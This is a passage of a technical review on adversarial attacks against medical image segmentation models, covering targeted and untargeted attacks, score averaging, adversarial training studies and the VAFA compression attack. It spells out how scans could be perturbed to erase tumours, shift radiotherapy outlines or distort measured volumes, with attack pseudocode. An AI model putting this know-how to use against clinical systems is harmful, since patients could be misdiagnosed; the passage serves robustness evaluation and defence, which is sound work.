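A targeted attack may find a perturbation that an untargeted attack missed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls untargeted attacks strictly easier in theory but notes that targeting each wrong class in turn can work better in practice. The two kinds of attack use different losses, so their searches follow different gradients and can end at different perturbations.

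*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compares targeted and untargeted attacks on defended classifiers of photographs. The targeted version of one attack reduced accuracy more than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons, and the targeted version of a second attack did so in 29 of 32. The targeted versions tried nine wrong classes per image, while the untargeted ones had five random restarts, so some of the advantage may come from extra attempts. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the untargeted versions did better.

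These results are consistent with the logic. Any perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label also produces a wrong label, so the untargeted attacks should have found it and did not. For segmentation, testers should therefore also compare every mask from a targeted attack with the correct mask. If the IoU is below the published robust score for that scan, the published score was too high. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every perturbation of a given size, can give a value of u that no later attack will lower.

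Averaging the results of each attack separately can also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose each of ten attacks breaks a different tenth of the images. Each attack leaves 90% accuracy, but someone who tries all ten breaks every image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommends taking the worst result for each image before averaging, and adds that even this can understate the true worst case. Similarly, a test that draws targets at random, as the tests of ASMA did, measures the average result across targets, while a real attacker could try several acceptable masks and use whichever works best.

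### Averages over patients

Papers usually publish one mean robust score for a whole test set. Averaging both sides of the bound shows that the mean target overlap is at most 1 minus the mean robust IoU, plus the mean IoU between the targets and the correct masks. If a model's true mean robust IoU were 0.8, no attack within the same budget could reach ASMA's mean target overlap of 0.97 on optic discs unless the targets already overlapped the correct discs by at least 0.77 on average.

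The mean robust IoU gives no such protection to an individual patient. Suppose 80 patients have a robust IoU of 0.95 and 20 have one of 0.20, so the mean is 0.80. For each of those 20, the limit still allows an IoU of up to 0.80 with a distant target. The other 80 results don't matter to an attacker who wants to harm one of those 20 patients, or who can choose whose scan to submit with a claim.

Even the limit on the mean disappears if researchers pool pixels from all patients before computing IoU. Croce and colleagues note that this is the usual way to compute mean IoU. Take one patient with a lesion of 10,000 pixels and another with a lesion of 100. An attack removes a tenth of the large lesion and all of the small one:

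```
pooled:       9,000 / 10,100  = 0.89
per patient:  (0.90 + 0) / 2  = 0.45
```

Halmosi and colleagues found such a gap on everyday photographs, where one defended model had a robust mean IoU of 33% when they pooled the images and 13% when they scored each image separately.

### Averages over classes

A segmentation score is often also a mean over classes. The following invented Dice scores under attack, for an abdominal model, average exactly 0.80:

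| Class | Robust Dice |
|---|---|
| Background | 0.99 |
| Liver | 0.97 |
| Spleen | 0.96 |
| Right kidney | 0.94 |
| Left kidney | 0.94 |
| Tumour | 0.00 |
| **Mean** | **0.80** |

The attack has erased the tumour or moved it somewhere it doesn't belong. Leaving out the background lowers the mean score across classes only to 0.76. The loss would be even easier to hide with more organs. In a ten-class model, the mean stays at 0.80 if the other nine classes average just 0.89. In a two-class model, the background alone keeps the mean at about 0.5 after an attack erases a small lesion.

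Croce and colleagues reasonably include the background in training and testing, since an attacker can alter background pixels as easily as any others. But a tester can attack the whole image and still report results for each class separately.

Averaging over classes is especially misleading for attacks that remove one object and leave the rest of the mask unchanged, such as the street-scene attacks that hide pedestrians. If the target for the abdominal scan removes only a small tumour, it matches the correct mask almost perfectly in five of the six classes, so their mean IoU is about 0.83. With a mean robust IoU of 0.8, the averaged bound does not limit this attack at all. For the tumour class alone, however, the target's IoU with the correct mask is zero, so if the true u for that class and patient is above zero, the tumour cannot be completely erased.

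### When a model fails the untargeted test

A model that does badly under untargeted attacks may still resist a particular target. An untargeted attack might drive the Dice score for a tumour to zero by emptying the mask, but the attacker may be unable to make the same model draw a tumour in the other lobe of the liver. When u = 0, the bound gives a limit of at least 1, which doesn't rule out a successful targeted attack but doesn't guarantee one either.

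Experiments with defended classifiers support the idea that targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that ten-step PGD did less damage to its defended models when aimed at randomly chosen classes than when untargeted. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) found adversarially trained classifiers more robust to targeted perturbations made on another model. But an attacker can choose from far more wrong outputs with a segmentation model than with a classifier, and some of those wrong masks differ from the correct one by only a few pixels. A random wrong class resembles a distant target, so these results are little evidence of how well a defence resists attacks that shift a margin slightly.

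### Which harms need a precise target

Some attackers don't need an exact outline. An attacker who wants a patient to appear free of disease can use any mask without a lesion, and one who wants to disrupt a clinic can use any useless mask. Untargeted tests cover both harms fairly well if they report the tumour class for each patient. Test sets should also include healthy patients, because otherwise they can't be used to measure whether an attack makes a healthy patient appear to have a lesion. Under the convention Kosub uses, two empty masks have an IoU of 1, so when the correct mask is empty, a single false lesion pixel lowers the IoU from 1 to 0. For these scans, the size of the false lesion is more informative than the IoU.

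An attacker who wants to distort a measurement needs the mask to have a particular area or volume, but many shapes will do. If the IoU with the correct mask can't fall below u, the measured size must lie between u times and 1/u times the true size. With u = 0.8, software could measure a 10 ml tumour as anything from 8 to 12.5 ml. An attacker able to alter two scans could increase the measured volume in the earlier one and reduce it in the later one, so that a stable tumour appeared to lose 36% of its volume. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* warns that even small segmentation errors can lead to wrong decisions when doctors follow a lesion over time.

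Moving a radiotherapy outline towards a healthy organ requires the most precision, because both position and shape matter and an oncologist will look at the result. It is also the harm that a high robust IoU is least able to rule out. A disc with a radius of 50 pixels can move eight pixels in any direction and still have an IoU of 0.82 with the original disc. If each pixel is 1 mm wide, a model with a true robust IoU of 0.8 could still place the whole outline 8 mm too close to the spinal cord.

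## What tests of adversarial training on medical scans have shown

Researchers have adversarially trained segmentation models on MRI and CT scans of the brain, heart, pancreas, prostate, lungs and other organs. These models usually kept far more of their Dice score under attack than ordinary models did. How much protection this shows depends on the strength of the attacks, which ranged from a single gradient step to a hundred. Only one of the studies included a targeted attack.

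### What "targeted" meant for brain tumours

In *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019), Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked and defended a 3D U-Net that outlines brain tumours. The journal version, *Robustifying Deep Networks for Medical Image Segmentation* (2021), adds a 2D U-Net. The researchers used MRI scans of 283 patients with glioma and kept a fifth for testing. The networks give each voxel one of four labels: enhancing tumour (which takes up contrast agent), necrotic or non-enhancing tumour, swelling around the tumour, and background.

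They tried three white-box attacks on the undefended network. One was FGSM, with a single step of 5% of the maximum intensity, or about 13/255. The second, iterative FGSM, divided the same total change into ten steps. The third, targeted iterative FGSM, moved the output towards a target mask. All three used a loss based on Dice instead of cross-entropy. These are the mean Dice scores against the correct mask:

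| Attack on the undefended 3D U-Net | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Targeted iterative FGSM | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report that Dice fell by up to 65%. This was the result of the untargeted iterative attack on enhancing tumour, while the targeted attack lowered Dice by 35% to 45%. Liu and colleagues describe the changes to the scans as nearly unnoticeable, but structural similarity to the original fell to 0.74 in the targeted attack and 0.47 in the untargeted iterative one.

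The attack had the same target for every patient, a mask that labels every voxel as necrotic or non-enhancing tumour, including the air around the head, which no doctor would believe. The scores measure only the distance from the correct mask, so they don't show how close the attack came to its target. It probably fell well short. If a tumour fills 5% of the volume and the model labels the whole volume as tumour, the Dice score for the whole tumour is 0.10, but the measured mean was 0.49. Liu and colleagues call iterative FGSM relatively ineffective for targeted attacks. They also distinguish their work from ASMA, which in their view has to solve a harder optimisation problem.

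### One-step training, tested with one step

Liu and colleagues tested their defences only with FGSM, not with the targeted attack, so their study does not show how either defence performs against even the crude all-tumour target.

For adversarial training, they perturbed each batch with one FGSM step and gave the clean and perturbed scans equal weight in the loss. They trained separate networks with ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Their other defence was distillation, in which a second network learns from the probabilities that a first network produces instead of from the hard labels. A temperature T controls how soft those probabilities are. Under FGSM with ε = 0.05, the 3D networks reached these Dice scores:

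| Defence | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Distillation, T = 5,000 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

These results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the undefended network's Dice score for the whole tumour on clean scans is 0.89 in the defence results and 0.75 in the attack results.

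Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation performed significantly better than adversarial training. Distillation had a clear advantage on enhancing tumour but almost none on the whole tumour. When they doubled the attack's ε to 0.1, the best adversarially trained 3D network scored 0.765 on the whole tumour and the best distilled one scored 0.759. The p-values in their tables appear to compare each defence with no defence, rather than the two defences with each other. Any advantage would also be weak evidence for distillation, because it is prone to gradient masking.

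The benefit was smaller in the 2D U-Net. Adversarial training raised its Dice score for enhancing tumour under the same attack from 0.44 to between 0.48 and 0.49, and none of these gains was statistically significant.

A one-step test such as FGSM is too weak to establish robustness. Liu and colleagues already had a stronger attack available, since ten small steps did much more damage to the undefended 3D network than one large step of the same total size. A test with FGSM alone might also have missed a collapse under PGD like the one Wong and colleagues found in their classifier.

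Liu and colleagues raise another possible problem, called label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct mask, so the perturbation contains information about that mask. A network trained on such perturbations may learn to use this information, and then score well on FGSM examples without becoming robust. Liu and colleagues left checking whether this happens in medical segmentation to future work.

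### Training against several steps

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, used a stronger attack in both training and testing. In their system, a coarse network finds the pancreas in a CT scan, and a fine network then refines its outline. They attacked and defended only the coarse network, using four-fold cross-validation on 305 abdominal scans.

The scans had a window of 340 HU, and the budget was 3% of it, or about 10 HU. The iterative attack took five steps of 3.4 HU. In adversarial training, the program started from a random point within the budget, took the same five steps, and trained the network on the perturbed scans alone. The mean Dice scores were:

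| Training | Clean | FGSM | Five-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Under attack, the undefended network lost nearly all of its clean Dice score, while the defended one kept more than four fifths of its own. The defence lowered the average Dice score on clean scans by 0.09. The standard deviation of the clean scores also rose, from 0.07 to 0.12, so the scores for some patients probably fell by much more than the average.

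The test used the same budget, number of steps and step size as the training, so it doesn't show what a more persistent attacker could do. A five-step attack damaged the defended network only slightly more than a one-step attack, which could mean that the network is robust or that five steps are too few to find the worst perturbations. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained lost more accuracy when they attacked it with more steps.

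Li and colleagues' program computes gradients on small cubes of the scan and combines them, but to save time it also skipped every cube that contained only background. The attack therefore did not try to create a false pancreas in most of the abdomen. A targeted attack meant to make a model mark an organ or lesion in the wrong place would perturb the regions that were skipped.

### A separate budget for each scan

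The loss of accuracy on clean scans is a practical obstacle because it would affect every patient, even if no attack ever occurred. Ma and Liang (2022) tried to reduce this loss in *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used program that automatically configures a U-Net for each dataset, on slices of heart, hippocampus and prostate MRI.

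They first gave all training slices the same budget, mixing clean and perturbed slices equally. Larger budgets improved the results under large perturbations but worsened them on clean slices and under small perturbations. Ma and Liang therefore gave each slice its own budget, which changes during training:

```
perturb slice i with PGD, within its current budget E(i)
if the loss on the perturbed slice is below a threshold:
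    E(i) ← E(i) + fixed step
otherwise:
    E(i) ← average of E(i) and the size of the perturbation PGD used
```

For segmentation, the threshold is the mean loss of a well-trained model on clean training data. The perturbation budget grows while the model's loss on perturbed scans is below this threshold, and otherwise stays the same or shrinks.

Ma and Liang tested the models against 100-step PGD and 10-step iterative FGSM attacks, raising the perturbation budget until Dice scores fell almost to zero. They reported that adaptive adversarial training made models more robust than training with a fixed budget, with little loss of accuracy on clean images and almost the same training time. The test sets were small, with three heart scans, five prostate scans and 35 hippocampus scans.

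This attack takes a hundred steps, more than the others described so far. The budgets are hard to compare, though, because Ma and Liang measured perturbations by their L2 norm. The same L2 budget allows an average change per pixel about six times smaller on the heart slices, which have 320×256 pixels, than on the hippocampus slices, which have 56×40. ASMA also uses the L2 norm, so it would be a natural attack to test on these models.

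The adaptive budget may do little for the most vulnerable patients, even if it improves the average score. A slice whose outline breaks easily gets a small budget, so the model trains with the smallest perturbations on the slices that are easiest to attack. Ma and Liang did score each test sample separately before averaging, and they note that pooling the voxels of all samples always gave a higher Dice score.

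### Ten tasks and a stronger set of attacks

Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) ran the broadest test in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, using the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of 2,633 CT and MRI volumes divided into ten tasks that cover different organs and tumours. Adversarial training on 3D scans takes a lot of computation, so they designed ROG, a network with only 2.6 million weights, for these tasks.

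Daza and colleagues also fine-tuned ROG with the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, which takes less computation. Free training repeats each batch several times in a row. On each repeat, one backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the image, so the program updates both and carries the perturbation into the next repeat. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and five repeats.

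The researchers tested with an adapted version of AutoAttack, the set of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Another, Square, is a black-box attack that tries random block-shaped changes. AutoAttack was built for classifiers, where an attack succeeds when the label changes. Segmentation needs a threshold for success, so the researchers counted an attack as successful when the Dice score fell below half of the mean clean score for the task.

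Under this rule, an attack can cause a great deal of harm and still count as a failure. Suppose the mean clean Dice for the liver is 0.95, so the threshold is 0.475. An attack that removes two thirds of a perfectly outlined liver leaves a Dice score of 0.50 and doesn't count as a success. Shrinking a lesion from a radius of 10 pixels to 8 leaves a Dice score of 0.78, far above the threshold. Daza and colleagues also report average Dice scores, which reflect smaller losses, but the rule gives no credit for causing a small, believable error.

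Measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. Daza and colleagues attacked ROG, with ordinary training, at a range of budgets and plotted its average Dice score over the ten tasks. The area under the curve was 0.48 with PGD and 0.30 with AutoPGD, so testing with PGD alone would have overestimated the model's robustness by 60%. In a comparison of single attacks, the stronger of two AutoPGD versions lowered Dice from 0.74 to 0.12, the other lowered it to 0.36, and Square lowered it to 0.58. FAB found no harmful perturbation.

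In their main tests, Daza and colleagues ran AutoPGD for only five iterations, at budgets from 5/255 to 16/255. Five iterations give AutoPGD little opportunity to adjust its step size, and Ma and Liang used 20 times as many steps for PGD. Daza and colleagues also varied the number of iterations from five to twenty in an additional test at 8/255. The budget is hard to convert to tissue density because the researchers cut off extreme intensities and standardised the rest. If 8/255 refers to the standardised values, it equals about 0.03 standard deviations, which is a different number of HU in each CT task.

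Free adversarial training generally raised Dice scores under attack, in most tasks without a major loss on clean scans. The gains were larger for big structures such as the liver and for well-defined ones such as the left atrium of the heart. Some of this difference may come from the Dice score, which penalises errors more heavily in small structures. The difference is still a concern for defending tumours, which are often small and poorly defined, and which an attacker has the most reason to alter.

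In one example, Daza and colleagues attacked a liver scan with AutoPGD at 8/255. ROG's outlines hardly changed, while an ordinarily trained nnU-Net missed the liver tumour entirely. An attacker might choose to cause that error, but this attack was untargeted and also broke up the rest of nnU-Net's mask, which would alert anyone who looked at it. An attacker using a mask-targeted attack would try to remove the tumour from the mask and keep the liver intact.

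ROG's small size also lowers its accuracy. On the Decathlon's official test data, ROG averaged 0.69 and nnU-Net 0.75. On lung tumours, ROG scored 0.36 and nnU-Net 0.69.

### Wavelets and near-perfect scores

*Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* reports the most impressive recent results. Its method, LNG-SWR, adds random noise inside the network during training. It also uses a wavelet transform to split the image into four bands: a coarse version and the horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. It then rebuilds the image from the coarse band and reweighted horizontal and vertical detail, leaving out the diagonal detail. The reasoning is that noise and adversarial perturbations are often in the fine detail. However, the network adds features from the rebuilt image to features from the original, so diagonal detail can still reach the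 network and an attacker can still exploit it.

Without adversarial training, LNG-SWR kept a Dice score of 0.65 under an L∞ attack on thyroid ultrasound and 0.49 on liver MRI, where a plain U-Net kept 0.38 and 0.22. The researchers combined it with adversarial training only on lung nodules in CT. These are the Dice scores there under PGD:

| Model | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.38 | 0.77 |
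| U-Net, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| LNG-SWR | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| LNG-SWR, adversarially trained | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The score in the last row matches the 0.87 that LNG-SWR with ordinary training scored on clean scans, which suggests that adversarial training removed almost all of the attack's effect. But the paper doesn't give a clean score for the adversarially trained version, so the actual drop is unknown.

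A weak attack could also explain such a result. *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* describes the PGD attack as having a "standard step size and budget" but gives neither ε nor the number of steps. The missing ε matters especially in CT. The scans had a window of 1,400 HU, so a budget of 8/255 would be 44 HU and one of 2/255 would be 11 HU. The attack wasn't negligible, since it lowered the undefended U-Net's score from 0.87 to 0.38, but the five-step attack on the pancreas lowered an undefended network's score to 0.02.

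The images also make the task easier to defend. The researchers cropped each one to the nodule and a margin of ten pixels, then enlarged it to 128×128. When a nodule fills much of the image, its Dice score falls slowly, as it does for a large structure. The crop also leaves hardly any room for a false nodule elsewhere, so an attacker's most realistic target would be a reshaped outline of the real one.

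Longer attacks are feasible on medical images. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* used 40 PGD steps in its untargeted attack.

### Screening scans instead of retraining the model

Adversarial training changes the segmentation model. In *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging*, Park, Bayat and colleagues (2020) left the model unchanged and placed two other networks in front of it. The first, a detector, learns to reproduce the frequency spectrum of normal brain MRI slices, and the system rejects any new slice whose spectrum the detector reproduces badly. The second, a reformer, redraws the accepted slices to look more like normal ones before they reach the segmentation model.

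The best detector separated clean slices from DAG examples with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same network given the ordinary image reached 0.91. Such a detector could in principle help against mask-targeted attacks, because it examines the scan and doesn't depend on whether the mask looks believable.

However, Park and colleagues made the DAG examples against the undefended segmentation models and did not optimise them to evade the detector. In an adaptive attack, an attacker with full knowledge of the defence would search for a perturbation that changes the mask while keeping the detector's error low. The figure of 0.98 therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists.

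Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, tested another kind of attack, which removes fine detail from the image instead of adding a perturbation. The attack lowered the IoU of a U-Net that outlines cell nuclei by up to 18%. They also trained on images altered in this way, but they report the results only for a classifier of tissue images, so the study doesn't show whether this defence protects segmentation.

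### No known test against a chosen mask

None of these studies attacked a defended model with a chosen target mask and measured how much the model's output overlapped with that mask. A limited literature search found no adversarially trained medical segmentation model that had been tested against ASMA or a successor. It found only two papers about the attacks themselves, the original by Ozbulak and colleagues and *Multiclass ASMA vs Targeted PGD Attack in Image Segmentation* (2022), which extends ASMA to a dataset with 21 classes and compares it with targeted PGD. The search may have missed a test, but on the available evidence nobody has shown whether adversarial training stops an attacker from making a medical model produce a chosen, believable mask.

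The published scores can't fill this gap, even with the bound on target overlap from the previous section. Li and colleagues measured a mean Dice of 0.66, which corresponds to a mean IoU of at least 0.49. If that score were a true worst case, the mean target overlap for a false pancreas that doesn't touch the real one could be no higher than 0.51. Under the same assumption, the limit for a separate false nodule would be 0.22 for the adversarially trained LNG-SWR, which had a mean IoU of 0.78 under the L∞ attack. But the bound sets no limit for a slightly shifted margin in either model.

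There is reason to expect adversarial training to give some protection against mask-targeted attacks. It makes a model's output change less under perturbations like those used in training, and a targeted attack within the same perturbation budget must also change the output. Only a targeted test can measure how much less the output changes in the direction an attacker wants. The existing targeted version of PGD could be used for this test.

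The table summarises the tests of adversarial training. Where it gives two Dice scores, the first is for clean scans and the second for scans under attack.

| Study | Scans and model | Adversarial training | Attack on the defended model | Budget in the test | Result | Tested against a chosen mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Brain tumour MRI; 3D and 2D U-Net | FGSM, one step, mixed with clean scans | FGSM, one step | L∞, 0.05 and 0.1 | Enhancing tumour, 3D, at 0.05: 0.66 → 0.53 (undefended: 0.67 → 0.38) | No; the targeted attack was used only on undefended networks |
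| Li and colleagues | Pancreas CT; coarse 3D network | Iterative FGSM, five steps | FGSM; iterative FGSM, five steps | L∞, 0.03 (10 HU) | 0.79 → 0.66 (undefended: 0.88 → 0.02) | No |
| Daza and colleagues | Ten CT and MRI tasks; ROG | Free training, five repeats, 8/255 | AutoAttack, five iterations in the main tests | L∞, 5/255 to 16/255 | Generally higher Dice under attack, with larger gains for large structures | No |
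| Ma and Liang | Heart, hippocampus and prostate MRI; nnU-Net | PGD with a fixed or adaptive budget, mixed with clean slices | PGD, 100 steps; iterative FGSM, ten steps | L2, raised until Dice was near zero | Adaptive budget more robust than fixed, with little loss on clean slices | No |
| *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* | Lung nodule CT; U-Net and LNG-SWR | PGD | PGD, number of steps not given | L∞ and L2, sizes not given | Dice under L∞ attack: U-Net 0.76, LNG-SWR 0.87 (without adversarial training: 0.38 and 0.70) | No |

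## Whether protection carries over to a different kind of perturbation

Adversarial training prepares a model for the kind of perturbation used in its training. For nearly all the medical models described so far, that meant small changes to individual pixels or voxels, and most tests used the same kind. An attacker can also warp, blur or compress a scan, which can change many voxels by more than the limit set in training and still leave the scan looking harmless.

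### A new loss or a new set of perturbations

An attacker can depart from the training conditions by changing the loss, the set of allowed perturbations, or both. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues:

```
attack used in training:             max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε   of   L(θ, x + δ, y)
new loss (mask-targeted attack):     min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε   of   L(θ, x + δ, t)
new set (for example, compression):  max over x' in S    of   L(θ, x', y)
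```

A mask-targeted attack within the perturbation budget can only produce perturbations that the training attack could also have produced. An attack that compresses the scan produces a different set of perturbations, many of which may fall outside the budget.

A limit on target overlap calculated for one set of perturbations applies to every target, but it doesn't restrict an attacker who uses another set.

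Research on photograph classifiers gives reason to doubt that protection carries over to new kinds of perturbation. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test suite that included four new attacks and found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to attacks absent from training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformation, which warps the image, transferred poorly to other perturbations and sometimes made a model more vulnerable to them.

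*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) derives a bound on how much robustness a model loses when it faces a harder set of perturbations than the one it was trained on. The bound depends on how far the model's internal features can move when an attacker perturbs the image. In tests on three photograph datasets, adding a penalty for this movement to adversarial training improved robustness to unforeseen attacks.

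### A compression attack on 3D scans

The most direct medical test is in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (Hanif, Naseer and colleagues, 2023). Its Volumetric Adversarial Frequency Attack (VAFA) works much like JPEG compression. It splits the scan into cubes and applies a 3D discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each one, which describes the cube as a sum of waves, with a coefficient for each wave's strength. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes and contrast, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail.

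VAFA then makes the coefficients coarser. It divides each one by an entry q in a quantisation table, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies by q again. With q = 20, a coefficient of 47 becomes 40 and a coefficient of 9 becomes 0. JPEG uses tables that make the loss hard to see, whereas VAFA learns a table that damages the segmentation:

```
set every table entry q to 1
repeat T times:
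    for each cube of the scan X:
        c  ← DCT(cube)
        c' ← round(c / q) · q
        new cube ← inverse DCT(c')
    X' ← all the new cubes, put back together
    q ← q + sign( gradient of [ Dice loss(X', Y) − similarity loss(X, X') ] )
    q ← clip(q, 1, q_max)
output X'
```

Y is the correct mask. The similarity loss grows as the structural similarity between the original and altered scans falls, so subtracting it steers the attack towards changes that are harder to see. Ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so VAFA replaces it with a smooth approximation.

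The cap q_max limits the values in the table but does not directly limit how much a voxel changes. If the transform preserves the L2 norm and intensities run from 0 to 255, rounding with q = 20 can change a cube's voxels by up to 10 grey levels in root mean square, and a single voxel by more. A PGD attack with a budget of 4 cannot change any voxel by more than 4 grey levels. VAFA examples can therefore lie well outside the set that PGD training covers.

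Hanif and colleagues also trained models against VAFA, a method they call Volumetric Adversarial Frequency Training (VAFT). It minimises three terms:

```
Dice loss(X, Y)  +  Dice loss(X', Y)  +  ‖ DCT(scores for X) − DCT(scores for X') ‖₁
```

The last term, the frequency consistency loss, penalises differences between the cosine transforms of the model's class scores for the clean and altered scans.

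### Training on one attack and testing with the other

Hanif and colleagues ran the cross-test on Synapse, a collection of 30 abdominal CT scans, using 18 for training and 12 for testing. The models were UNETR and UNETR++, which combine convolutional filters with a transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the scan to each other. PGD took 20 steps with a budget of 4/255, and VAFA took 20 steps with q_max = 20 on cubes 32 voxels wide. The Dice scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, so 65.5 means 0.655:

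| Model | Training | Clean | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNETR | Ordinary | 74.3 | 62.7 | 32.2 |
| UNETR | Against PGD | 73.5 | 65.5 | 42.5 |
| UNETR | Against VAFA | 74.7 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| UNETR | Against VAFA, with consistency loss | 75.7 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| UNETR++ | Ordinary | 84.7 | 77.5 | 45.3 |
| UNETR++ | Against PGD | 75.4 | 67.8 | 38.2 |
| UNETR++ | Against VAFA | 81.9 | 69.1 | 76.5 |
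| UNETR++ | Against VAFA, with consistency loss | 82.7 | 70.6 | 78.2 |

Hanif and colleagues conclude that models trained against VAFA resist both kinds of attack, but models trained on voxel changes remain vulnerable to VAFA. This vulnerability is clear in both networks. For example, the PGD-trained UNETR lost 8 points under PGD and 31 under VAFA.

The rest of the conclusion is less convincing when the scores are compared with those from ordinary training. PGD training raised UNETR's score by only 2.8 points under PGD but by 10.3 under VAFA, so some protection carried over. VAFA training raised the score by 34.1 points under VAFA and by 2.1 under PGD. The VAFA-trained and PGD-trained networks score about the same under PGD mainly because this PGD attack did little damage even to the undefended network.

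PGD training lowered UNETR++'s score by 9.3 points on clean scans, 9.7 under PGD and 7.1 under VAFA, compared with no defence. VAFA training greatly improved the score under VAFA but lowered it by 8.4 points under PGD. Hanif and colleagues retrained UNETR++ in six ways, and every version scored lower under PGD than the undefended network.

*Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* suggests how training against one attack could weaken a model against other perturbations. Training against an attack that erodes low frequencies pushes the model to rely on high ones, while training against an attack on fine detail pushes it to rely on low ones. That could explain why VAFA training weakened UNETR++ against PGD. It doesn't easily explain why PGD training also weakened the network against PGD. That result looks more like a problem with the training.

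The PGD settings could be part of that problem. Each step was 3/255, three quarters of the budget, so the attack could make only coarse adjustments. On the undefended UNETR++, one-step FGSM lowered Dice to 73.1, a larger drop than 20 steps of PGD caused. A well-tuned PGD attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, so the true worst-case Dice is probably lower than the values in the PGD column.

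VAFA's greater damage doesn't seem to come simply from more visible changes. Hanif and colleagues measured perceptual similarity with LPIPS, which compares images using the features of a neural network, and reported it on a scale where 100 means identical. On the undefended UNETR, PGD with a budget of 8/255 gave a similarity of 95.3 and a Dice score of 50.8. VAFA with q_max = 30 gave a higher similarity of 96.9 but a Dice score of only 29.8. However, the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger when both change voxels by the same amount.

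The Dice scores also include the background, which is one of the 14 classes in Synapse. If the background stayed at 99, the 13 organs in the PGD-trained UNETR averaged about 63 under PGD and 38 under VAFA. If these were true worst cases, an attacker trying to make the model predict organs in places that don't overlap the real ones could achieve a mean overlap with the target of at most 0.54 within the PGD budget and 0.76 within VAFA's set.

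The consistency loss added at most 1.7 points in any column of the table. According to Hanif and colleagues' code page, the UNETR they released without the consistency loss also lacked the Dice loss on clean scans. If the table used that model, some or all of this small gain may come from the Dice loss.

Results on ACDC, a set of heart MRI scans, also cast doubt on whether VAFA training protects against PGD in general. After VAFA training with the consistency loss, UNETR scored 83.4 on clean scans and 73.1 under VAFA, but only 60.6 under PGD, even with a small PGD budget of 2/255. Background is one of the four classes averaged in each score, so the heart structures alone probably averaged about 48 under PGD. Hanif and colleagues report no PGD-trained model for this dataset.

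### Attacks made on a different model

For a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the hospital's model needs a substitute, called a surrogate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on six undefended architectures: two convolutional networks, two with transformers and two based on Mamba, a newer design for processing long sequences. It set the budget at 8/255 for PGD and q_max at 30 for VAFA. BTCV is the same collection as Synapse.

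The table gives the average loss in Dice points. The white-box columns average all six models, and the transfer columns average the five models that received perturbations made on a U-Net.

| Dataset | White-box PGD | White-box VAFA | PGD from U-Net | VAFA from U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV, abdominal CT | 41.3 | 56.2 | 1.3 | 43.4 |
| AbdomenCT-1k, abdominal CT | 47.9 | 58.7 | 2.9 | 49.1 |
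| ACDC, heart MRI | 61.5 | 33.0 | 2.0 | 23.3 |
| Hecktor, head and neck tumours | 38.9 | 26.7 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

With full access to the model, neither attack was always stronger. PGD did nearly twice as much damage as VAFA on heart MRI, so a tester who used VAFA alone would have missed the greater weakness. Without access, PGD did almost no damage on three of the four datasets, while VAFA still ruined many abdominal outlines.

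*Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) had earlier also found poor transfer between segmentation models, using ordinary photographs. The perturbations changed at least 96% of pixel labels on the original model but transferred poorly to others, possibly because different models use the surrounding context differently. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) presents a method that significantly improves transfer, so the poor transfer of plain PGD is weak evidence that keeping a model secret protects it.

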